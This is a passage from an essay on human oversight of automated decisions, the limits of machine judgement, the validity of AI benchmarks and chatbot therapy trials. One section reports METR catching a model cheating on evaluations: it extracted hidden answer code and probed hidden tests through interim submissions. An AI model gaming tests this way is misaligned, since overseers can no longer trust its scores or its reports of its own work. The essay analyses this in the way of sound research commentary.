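Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. If a system uses faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

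These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A European housing office therefore has until December 2027.

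Article 14 is better than many of the policies that Green criticised, because it requires oversight to be effective and mentions automation bias as one reason it may not be. But it mostly regulates what the reviewer is able to do. The doctors in Pakistan were also able to reject the faulty advice, and their awareness of automation bias did not protect them from it. An office could give its clerk a manual, training and an override button and still have no evidence that she catches any mistakes, and the Act leaves it to the office to find out whether she does.

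### The outcome on which both sides are scored

All these comparisons need a recorded outcome, such as a grade, a diagnosis or a missed court date, and they score the person and the rule on how well each predicts it. The rule has an advantage because it was built to predict only that outcome. A judge may release a mother who is likely to miss her hearing because jail would cost her children their home. If she misses it, the researchers count the release as an error. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted-payoff bias. They checked whether their program's gains came at the expense of other things judges might care about, such as violent crime and racial disparities, and found that the gains remained. But they could check only what the court had recorded, which did not include whether a defendant's children would lose their home.

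If the outcome is a bad proxy, the comparison can even favour the worse judge. Suppose researchers had tested the hospital program against a doctor who was excellent at spotting illness, and scored both on the next year's medical costs. The program would probably have won because of the same fault that made it harmful.

An early form of this objection was that the results might differ for some more important, longer-term outcome than grades. Dawes replied that his critics had had 25 years to produce an example and had failed. This is a fair answer for outcomes that somebody could have recorded, but not for those that nobody can record. Dawes said that a graduate school would really like to predict something like "professional self-actualization", for which he had no good definition. He suggested adding up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation anyway. This may well be the best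 anyone can do, but no study of the kind he relied on could show that.

The objection also has limits, because a judge who says she was pursuing some unrecorded good has not shown that she achieved it or pursued it consistently. The judges whose overrides were no better than random may have been serving other purposes, or they may have been guessing. People who appeal to an outcome outside the record should be able to say what it is, and others can then usually find some way to look for it.

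### When a reviewer adds something

The housing office might still want a clerk to review its program's decisions. The evidence suggests that she will improve on them only under certain conditions, most importantly when she has information the program lacks. In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists read X-rays better when they also had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, but that seeing the AI's prediction did not consistently help. The officers who doubted the alarm from Thule also had information their system lacked. To get such information, the clerk has to ring Aisha and ask where she pays rent.

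Ringing people takes time, and a reviewer with thirty seconds for each file can only agree with the program or guess. The office would do better to send her fifty files a week to work through on her own than to have her approve five thousand. But if the program picks the fifty files with the least certain results, it will miss Aisha, whose record looks ordinary. The office therefore needs other ways to select files, such as picking some at random and giving claimants a telephone number to request a review.

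The clerk also needs the authority to act on what she learns. A formal power to override the program is not enough. She will soon learn to agree with it if she must write a page of reasons for each override and nothing otherwise, or if her manager blames her for every override that turns out badly and nobody for the program's errors. If overriding is easy and nobody keeps count, she will act as the bail judges did.

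So the office has to tell her how her decisions turned out. Grove and Meehl recommend that clinics keep a tally of their formulas' hits and misses, and note that a supervised clerk can do this as part of routine work. The office can do the same for its overrides by counting how many corrected an error and how many created one. Selective labels make this difficult. The office may later discover that it paid a claimant it should have refused, but a claimant it wrongly refused often gives up, and the file then looks the same as a correct refusal. To find these errors, the office has to fully investigate a random sample of refusals, including ones on which the program and the clerk agreed.

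## Whether systems that learn from data escape the argument

An experienced clerk on the phone to Aisha may hear a pause and decide to ask one more question about the flat. If the clerk's manager told her to write down how she knows when to ask, she might produce half a page of rules, and a new clerk who followed them would miss most of what she catches. Several writers concluded from skills like hers that programmers could never put good judgement into a machine, but they had in mind programs whose rules people wrote by hand. Many newer systems learn from examples instead, so nobody has to write the rules down.

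### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. A man can pick out his sister's face in a crowd without knowing how he does it. In an earlier book, Polanyi worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the cyclist's turn must be inversely proportional to the square of his speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and nobody learns to ride by studying it.

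The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based a case against artificial intelligence on knowledge of this kind. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that how people perceive details depends on what they take the whole to be. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Most of a situation stays in the background, where it affects what people notice without their paying attention to it. Dreyfus held that a computer has no such background, because it must take up every piece of information "explicitly or not at all".

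In *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) illustrated the difficulty with a children's story that an early researcher had tried to make a program understand. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, though grammatically it should refer to the old one. A programmer could add a rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but the rule doesn't hold for marbles or biscuits. These exceptions have exceptions too, since a child may already have too many marbles.

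Researchers in artificial intelligence had met a related difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. A program that uses logic to reason about an action needs statements of both what the action changes and what it leaves alone. If Tom moves into a hostel, his address changes but his date of birth does not, and the program can't conclude that the date stays the same unless it has been given a rule that says so. With 50 kinds of action and 200 recorded facts, a programmer might need to write 50 × 200 = 10,000 statements, nearly all of them specifying that an action leaves a fact unchanged. Logicians later found compact ways to state that facts persist unless something changes them. Philosophers also use the name for the wider problem of how people pick out what matters from everything they know without going through it all. For example, Tom's move could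 affect his benefit, his place in the queue for a flat and whether he can keep his dog.

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) called his version of this the circularity of relevance. People can tell which facts matter only if they know what sort of situation they are in, and they can know that only by recalling the relevant past situations. He imagined a baseball manager with a computer full of statistics, deciding whether to use a substitute batter in a day game against a left-handed pitcher. The substitute's average is lower than that of the man he would replace, both overall and against left-handed pitchers, but higher in day games. The manager could not work out which of these averages to go by from more statistics.

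Terry Winograd wrote one of the most admired early programs, which obeyed typed commands about toy blocks. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores rejected the approach behind it. In one example, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told that there is, can't find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the aubergine. The answer is true but useless, because what counts as water depends on why the person asked. Winograd and Flores argued that when a programmer fixes a set of objects and properties in advance, the program cannot take account of anything else. They also held that speaking to someone involves making commitments, and that a program cannot make them. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) draw on their work to argue that computation alone cannot produce consciousness. Even if they are right, a system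 might handle Aisha's claim well without being conscious.

### What learning changes

Dreyfus had asked what could replace rules, and by 1992 he had seen the answer in neural networks. The designer of a network gives it examples of inputs with the right outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the network's many numerical settings until it produces those outputs. No programmer has to decide in advance which features of a case matter. If skilled people show in their actions what they can't put into words, a network may be able to learn it from records of those actions. Polanyi's point therefore counts against writing rules, but it gives no reason to think that learning from examples, as apprentices do, will fail.

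Language models extend this to the background. Their developers train them on huge amounts of text, in which people take for granted most of what Dreyfus thought a programmer would have to spell out. They can also read what a form has no room for. Aisha, for example, may have sent the housing office a letter explaining that she still pays rent on her flat. Two claimants with identical forms may have written very different letters, and a system that reads the letters can treat the claimants differently.

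Dreyfus underestimated what learning could do. In 1972 he thought further progress in recognising speech was unlikely, and learned systems have since proved him wrong. In 1992 he wrote that the neural-network approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". One of his reasons was that a feature may matter only in combination with others. With 30 yes-or-no features there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and he could not see how a program would gather statistics on them all. The layers of a modern network compute new features from the old ones, and each example adjusts settings that many different cases share. What the network learns from one case therefore carries over to others, without a separate tally for each combination.

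Programming offers some of the best recent evidence, because programmers describe faults to one another in informal language that assumes much shared knowledge. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark, a standard set of automatically scored tasks, drawn from the history of real software projects. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Engineers who checked the tasks for OpenAI judged 249 of them broken. Even if the best model passed all 249, it must also have passed 338 of the other 482, or 70 per cent.

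OpenAI's check also included a test of relevance. It used AI agents, systems that can inspect files and run programs on their own, to review tasks with suspect instructions. The agents had to decide whether an instruction left out something essential or only something a competent programmer could work out from nearby code and the project's conventions. Dreyfus's baseball manager faced a similar question. The engineers, five to a task, agreed with the agents' diagnosis in 74 per cent of cases. A researcher made the final decision on the agents' findings, so the result does not show that the agents could have done the job alone. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that a computer can use only what somebody has made explicit.

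### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith accepted that learned systems repair a real fault. Early researchers had assumed that the world comes already divided into objects with properties, like the fields of a form, whereas learned systems work on much finer detail and find divisions of their own. Yet he denied that this would lead to judgement. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a summary of a lecture on the book's theme, he defined reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to the situation. He expected reckoning systems to change the world, but thought that nothing in AI as then conceived came near to judgement. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains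 that more computing power would not remove the barrier, because it lay in how algorithms engage with the world.

Smith holds that someone who judges is answerable to the world, not only to a description of it. The people who assessed the alarm from Thule had a report of missiles, and they asked whether missiles were really coming. A reckoning system might calculate that the report was improbable, given its other data. Smith objects that such a system would check only whether its representations were consistent. It would not care about the missiles or the cities, so in his view it could not take responsibility for being right.

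A critic can reply that a system with enough data about the moon and Khrushchev's travels might have rejected the alarm just as quickly. If a reckoning system and a person always reached the same decision, it would be hard to say what evidence could show that only the person was judging. Smith's claim is easier to assess as a prediction that the two will reach different decisions in situations nobody prepared for.

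*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) raises a different objection, that Smith's conception of judgement is "highly idealized". It may be a fair standard for intelligence, but its implications for when and how people should use AI are less clear than Smith suggests. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm would not have met his standard, and neither would a clerk at the end of a long shift. An office choosing between a clerk and a program may therefore get judgement of Smith's kind from neither.

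Agents also make the word "representations" somewhat harder to apply. A programming agent runs its code, reads the error and tries again, and whether the code crashes is a fact about a real machine. But such an agent corrects itself towards whatever signals success, which may differ from what its users want. Researchers can measure how large that difference is and whether it is shrinking.

### Where people still choose what to leave out

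Dreyfus's more durable remarks about neural networks concern the people who train them. When people supply the examples, he wrote in 1992, whoever decides which examples are good "is furnishing the intelligence", and the network only captures it. The network also cannot detect when its training has gone out of date. He suggested that after the 1973 oil crisis, even the trainers might not have known which answers were now correct. A program that learns by trial and error needs no examples, but someone must write a rule that sets the reward for each step. That rule is more or less determined when the task is a game, but not when it is dealing with people.

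Defenders of Dreyfus can therefore say that the gap between encoding and world is still there, but in a different place. People no longer list the relevant features, but they still choose the training data, the label, the objective and the scoring method, and they can leave something out with each choice. The hospital program that predicted cost had all the diagnoses it needed but failed because of its label. Developers now often replace a written reward rule with people's ratings of a system's answers, which Dreyfus did not foresee. But a rating is a proxy for the quality of an answer, because it records what somebody thought after reading it, perhaps quickly.

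The claim is too easy to defend when it is stated this broadly. A master craftsman also chooses what an apprentice sees, and the apprentice can still learn the trade. The claim becomes interesting if the choices lead to regular faults that are not visible in a high score. Software is a good place to look for such faults, because automatic tests score the code and other programmers then have to work with it.

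### Passing the tests and doing the job

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Human programmers had already completed each task, taking between 20 minutes and four hours, and had written tests for their solutions. The model did not see these tests. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), the model's code passed all the tests for a task 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was good enough to add to its project without changes.

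Eleven of those 15 had already failed the tests, which makes the zero less striking. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting faults and one did not do its main job. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of these, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the average task had taken. Four submissions are far too few for a general conclusion, and METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, made the judgements.

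METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), corrected both weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had proposed for 95 tasks, along with 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68 per cent of the human ones.

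METR therefore measured the models against 68 per cent, so a model whose changes the maintainers approved 34 per cent of the time would score 34/68, or 50 per cent. On this scale, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 points below the automatic score, and roughly half the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Without the correction the gap is 35 points, so a good part of that larger gap comes from maintainers being strict or inconsistent with everyone. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better. The newest model tested dates from 2025.

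These results concern tests that are too easy to satisfy. OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, found the opposite fault. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the tasks.

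- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular way of solving the problem. One task required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.
- The other 5.1 per cent had assorted faults.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gives 59.4 per cent as the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. The figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the 500, though there may be more flawed tasks among those OpenAI did not audit. The Decoder also points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire a benchmark that can flatter its rivals. But Epoch AI, a research group outside OpenAI, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

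METR had found little sign of overly strict tests. Its maintainers reviewed rejected changes for 27 tasks and found an acceptable change for only one task. The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a task with a bad test may also get bad answers. Together, they mean that a score can be too high for some tasks and too low for others, and these errors do not necessarily cancel out.

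OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of certain tasks or the original programmers' solutions, which were public and had got into the training data. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows it recalling roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter and concluding that hidden tests would check for it. This is an impressive use of background knowledge, but it is not evidence that the model could fix a fault whose solution nobody had published.

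In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation later that year after estimating that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that accepted incomplete work. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, but the best model passed about 587, so at least roughly 105 of its passes were on broken tasks.

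### When the model games the test

A model can also exploit the scoring. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it used interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The time-horizon estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts.

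| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same in all three rows. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

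Dreyfus's argument does not explain this behaviour well, because finding a hidden answer takes a good sense of what is relevant. METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. The model pursued the score at the expense of the task, which fits Smith's distinction better. Still, a system that cheats may be capable of judgement, as a student who steals an exam paper is, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. The result shows that one model often failed to stay answerable to its task, but not that every learned system must fail to.

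### Benchmarks beyond software

Programming has unusually good automatic tests, so other fields may well be worse off. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, the latest from 2024, in *Measuring what Matters*. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition, for instance of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of all the articles, 53.4 per cent gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

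Some of the faults are easy to overlook. For example, a benchmark may reuse questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model handles harder numbers. The review's percentages are approximate because they depend on 29 specialists' readings. When two of them coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines validity more directly by applying tests of convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks.

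People can't tell from a poor benchmark how good a system is, but that doesn't mean the system is bad. The same flaw can affect the system itself, though, because developers often train models on tasks that a program can score. METR suggested in 2025 that models might therefore become better at work that is easy to check than at other work. This would be another example of Dreyfus's point about the reward rule. METR added that the problem may ease if language models become reliable judges of qualities that fixed tests can't capture, such as clear documentation.

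### Telling "moved" from "closed"

Learned systems disprove the claims that a machine can use only explicit facts and that it is confined to objects and properties a programmer chose in advance. If two claimants look identical in everything a system receives, no amount of training will help it tell them apart. This limit holds for any fixed record, but it is weaker for an agent that can seek more information, for example by messaging Aisha to ask where she pays rent. The agent still needs some reason to ask. Nothing in Ruth's file mentions the man who is looking for her, and she may not volunteer that information to a machine. Dreyfus's points about who chooses the examples and the reward, and about what happens when the world changes after training, also still hold.

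To find out whether the gap has closed, researchers would have to look at qualities that nobody scored. METR's follow-up contains some evidence of this kind, but it is mixed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, a substantial share of the changes went from failing the automatic tests to failing only on code quality. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved mainly in quality, which the benchmark does not score. But compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced more changes that passed the tests and still, in the maintainers' view, did not do their main job. Maintainers' approval also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, though METR calls that evidence weak. When only the models that led the field on release are included, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

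A better experiment would set its criteria after the models were trained and keep them from the developers. People affected by the work would judge it without knowing who had done it. Human professionals would do the same tasks, with the same chances to revise as the models. Researchers would repeat the experiment with new criteria for each generation of models. If the judges accepted the models' work as often as the professionals' in every round, the gap would have closed for that kind of work. If the models caught up only on qualities that developers had started to score, and fell behind again on new criteria, the gap would have moved to qualities that developers were not yet scoring.

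The housing office could run a small version of the test that also covers Dreyfus's worry about change. Suppose Tom's night shelter starts renting out rooms by the month, so its address no longer means a claimant is homeless. Nobody tells the system, but a few claimants mention their new rooms in letters. The office would see whether the system flags its old conclusion as doubtful before anyone corrects it. The clerks should take the same test, since some of them might keep treating the shelter's residents as homeless for months.

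## Whether some decisions should stay with people however well machines perform

Suppose the housing office's system keeps passing that test. It detects that the shelter has changed before the clerks notice, pays Aisha correctly, and over a year makes fewer mistakes than they would. Weizenbaum would still have kept such a system out of some jobs. In a passage from his 1976 book that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, he accepted that computers can make court decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

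Better performance cannot refute this, because Weizenbaum had already granted it. But he did not make clear what was wrong with the bases on which machines decide, and at least four arguments could support him. The first is that whoever decides must act for the right reasons, the second is that someone must answer for the decision, the third is that the person affected deserves consideration as an individual, and the fourth is that handing such decisions to machines changes how people see themselves. Philosophers have worked out several of these arguments most fully for weapons that choose their own targets.

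### Acting for the right reasons

In a 2015 paper, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagined an autonomous weapon that picks lawful targets as reliably as a good soldier. They compared it to a sociopathic soldier who kills only the people he is allowed to kill, but to whom moral reasons mean nothing. Most people would be uneasy about an army that knowingly recruited such soldiers, even if its record were clean. The philosophers argued that the same objection applies to the weapon, because it cannot treat anything as a reason. They thought this objection always counts against using such weapons, but that a weapon that made far fewer mistakes could outweigh it.

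John Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots?*, illustrates the critics' reply with hypothetical figures. If a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time, choosing the soldier means 15 more wrongful attacks in every 100. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, adds that real soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, and prefers a machine that cannot act for the wrong ones. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the argument as unsound.

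These replies are strong where lives are at stake, but they don't show that the reasons behind a decision are unimportant. In 2007 Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge who, among other misconduct, had tossed a coin to decide which parent would have a child for part of the Christmas holiday. Either outcome might have been acceptable, but the parents were entitled to a judge who thought about the choice.

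Unlike the result of a coin toss, the output of a good program depends on the facts of the case. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that the program also has reasons behind it, since people chose its data and its aim before it was used on anyone. This account fits a benefit rule better than a prison sentence. The people who wrote the benefit rule weighed rents and incomes in general and had never heard of Tom, whereas a prison sentence is supposed to express blame for what one person did.

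The argument from reasons is strongest where the reasons are part of what somebody receives. An apology is worth little from someone who regrets nothing, but Aisha's benefit pays the same rent whatever the clerk was thinking. Therapy can be like either one. A breathing exercise may work whoever suggests it, but a patient who talks about her son's death may want the listener to be sorry.

### Somebody to answer for it

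Weizenbaum complained that nobody is responsible for a machine's output. In 2007, Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. If one kills a civilian, its programmers did not choose the target, its commander could not have predicted the choice, and punishing the weapon makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller reply that responsibility is not the crucial moral question and ask instead whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly.

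The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that engineers should want military robots to interpret human blame and respond to it. Such robots would be useful if they corrected themselves when people blamed them. But a victim's family may also want an explanation and compensation, and a robot has no money to give them.

An institution can answer for decisions made by a machine. The Australian government paid for the harm caused by Robodebt, although no court decided whether senior officials had known that the scheme was unlawful. This suggests that a person need not make each decision, as long as some body must explain it, correct it and pay for the damage. The law can impose those duties on an office that uses a machine.

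Putting a person's name on the decision is a weaker safeguard. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), Nevada planned to have an AI system read the transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who spends five minutes on three hours' work has not judged the case, though the claimant can see from her signature whom to blame. The agency would also investigate each case in which the referee departed from the system's recommendation, which gives her a reason to accept it.

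### Consideration as an individual

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, try to base the objection to autonomous weapons on the respect that people owe one another even in war. Defenders of the weapons usually reply that an artillery shell shows its victims no respect either. That reply is weaker for a court or a benefits office, where people have long expected a person to hear their case.

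A common complaint is that machines judge a person by what other people did. Suppose that nine in ten claimants whose records look like Aisha's have secretly let out their flats. An office that refuses them all will be right nine times in ten, but that figure would be the same whether or not Aisha had let out hers. A neighbour's report of seeing tenants move in does depend on what Aisha did, because without tenants the neighbour would have seen nothing. Some philosophers hold that only this kind of evidence can justify blaming her.

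Huq accepts that the difference may matter when the state assigns blame or wants to deter people, but he points out that most public uses of machine learning are predictions. He also denies that the difference separates machines from people, since a program can receive the neighbour's statement and a clerk may rely on a hunch about women who look after their parents. So Aisha's complaint is about the evidence the office used, and it would apply equally to a clerk who refused her because of the nine in ten.

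Using a human official is not always more respectful either. Huq observes that a person who goes before a hurried official has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who may simply dislike her. Tom has explained to several clerks why he has no home, and he might prefer a machine.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq tests his doubts on a hard case from Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. The check was wrong, and she was cleared only because one conscientious person looked into it. The case seems to support giving everyone a right to have such a person review their case.

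He objects that a right to human review would bring appeals from claimants the machine had rightly refused as well as from people like her. He calls these claimants "Elizabeth Taylors", and the reviewer would have no easy way to tell them from the Catherines. Wealth and education might be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Money paid to an undeserving claimant after a wrongful reversal could also have gone to a needy one. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some courts almost doubled. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

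Huq would rather fix the system than help people one at a time, and he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, agrees and thinks people may one day demand a right to decisions by machines. He notes that eBay's automated dispute tool works so well that customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it odd that lawmakers insist most on a human in the loop when the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport.

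These writers are right that a claimant usually cares more about getting the correct decision than about who makes it. Refusing a good machine can also do harm. Huq describes how residents pressured Flint, Michigan, into dropping an effective program for locating defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer of them.

But a calibrated system can still fail Catherine Taylor. In the narrow statistical sense, a program is well calibrated if 94 per cent of the people it gives a 94 per cent chance of being entitled really are entitled. In the earlier example of 60 misfits among 1,000 identical records, a program that gave every applicant a 94 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not identify any of the misfits. Huq's version of the right also includes due process, privacy and equality. Due process often includes a chance to say what the record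 leaves out, and whoever or whatever hears the claimant must then be able to check what she says and change the decision.

Huq also worries that correcting individual errors leaves a bad system in place. An office can avoid this by recording each correction and looking for a pattern. And Taylor had a claim to her housing assistance whether or not hearing her lowered the national error rate, just as an overcharged customer has a claim to a refund.

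Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They hold that this argument overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Huq concedes part of this, since he would not use machines for ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements. Those judgements include much of what Weizenbaum wanted to reserve for people, such as much of the work of criminal courts.

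### How people come to see themselves

Weizenbaum feared that machine therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, an image of humanity that he thought "prohibitively costly to human culture". Kuipers thought it would be bad in practice to encourage the belief that a person is only a machine, because people seem to owe a machine much less than they owe one another.

This is a prediction about what people will come to believe, so researchers can partly test it. The consumer researchers Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill reported experiments in which people who saw humanlike emotional abilities in a machine went on to see real people as less human. That is close to what Weizenbaum feared, although brief experiments can't show what years of using such machines would do. It is also not obvious that talking to a program would make a patient feel more like an object than taking a pill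 or reading a self-help book does. The risk may be greater with a program because it appears to do what a therapist does, and the patient may conclude that a therapist does nothing more.

Huq suggests that what seems dehumanizing now may seem ordinary to the next generation. He may be right, but Weizenbaum feared exactly that. If people stopped minding, it could mean either that his fear was baseless or that it had come true, and surveys of whether patients mind could not show which. Researchers would have to measure something else, such as how patients treat other people.

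### Chatbots as therapists

Weizenbaum could only speculate about machine psychotherapy in 1976. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomized trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot they had trained on therapy conversations written by experts. The 210 adults in the trial had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 people Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

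After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among Therabot's users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and concerns linked to eating disorders also improved more with Therabot. People used it for more than six hours on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists.

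The trial compared people using Therabot with people on a waiting list, so it cannot show whether a therapist would have done better. Some of the benefit may have come from getting attention of any kind. The trial was short and excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary. It is therefore evidence about a supervised chatbot for people who were not in the greatest danger.

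For many patients, though, the realistic alternative is no treatment. Jacobson has estimated that the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 people with depression or anxiety. A rule that only humans may provide therapy does not create more therapists. Anyone who defends such a rule has to explain to a depressed person on a waiting list why waiting is better for her than using a program that would probably help.

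A trial by the psychologist Liana Spytska, also from 2025, did compare a chatbot with therapists. It involved 104 women with anxiety disorders in active war zones. On one standard scale, anxiety fell by 45 per cent among the women who had three hour-long sessions a week with a therapist and by 30 per cent among those who used the chatbot. Few health services could offer that much therapy, however. Because the trial had no untreated group, it can't show how much of the 30 per cent fall was due to the chatbot.

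*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) studied general language models, such as GPT-4o, and commercial therapy bots rather than a specially trained system. The researchers drew up standards from guidance for therapists and tested how the models responded to people with various conditions. Some replies expressed stigma, especially towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence. Others were unsafe, such as those that went along with the delusion of a user who said he knew he was dead. The researchers suspected that this was because models tend to give the answers users want. Larger and newer models had the problem too, though developers have since replaced the models tested.

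The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because Therabot's developers trained it for therapy, supervised it, and excluded some of the kinds of patients with whom general models did worst. Together, the evidence suggests that an office or a clinic should not treat all "AI therapy" as the same.

Moore and colleagues also raised an objection that would still apply to better models. They argued that a therapeutic alliance, the working bond between therapist and patient, requires human characteristics such as an identity and a stake in what happens. Therabot's users reported such a bond, and their ratings count against the claim if the alliance is a feeling that helps patients recover. But patients' ratings cannot show that an alliance exists if it means that somebody is committed to the patient.

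The same limit applies to the argument from right reasons. A trial can show that patients get better, but not that a listener ought to care about them. Trials are relevant to individual consideration because they can show whether a system notices what is unusual about a patient. Answerability depends on who has to act when a conversation goes wrong. The Dartmouth staff took on that role during their trial, but a company selling the same software might not.

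Evidence could strengthen or weaken the argument about self-image more than the others, but the therapy trials have concentrated on symptoms. Cathy Fang and colleagues looked at wider effects in a 2025 MIT and OpenAI study of 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on ChatGPT and less sociable. The researchers did not control how much each person used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. A longer therapy trial could compare how patients of chatbots and patients of therapists treat their friends and families a year later.

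### Where lawmakers have drawn the line

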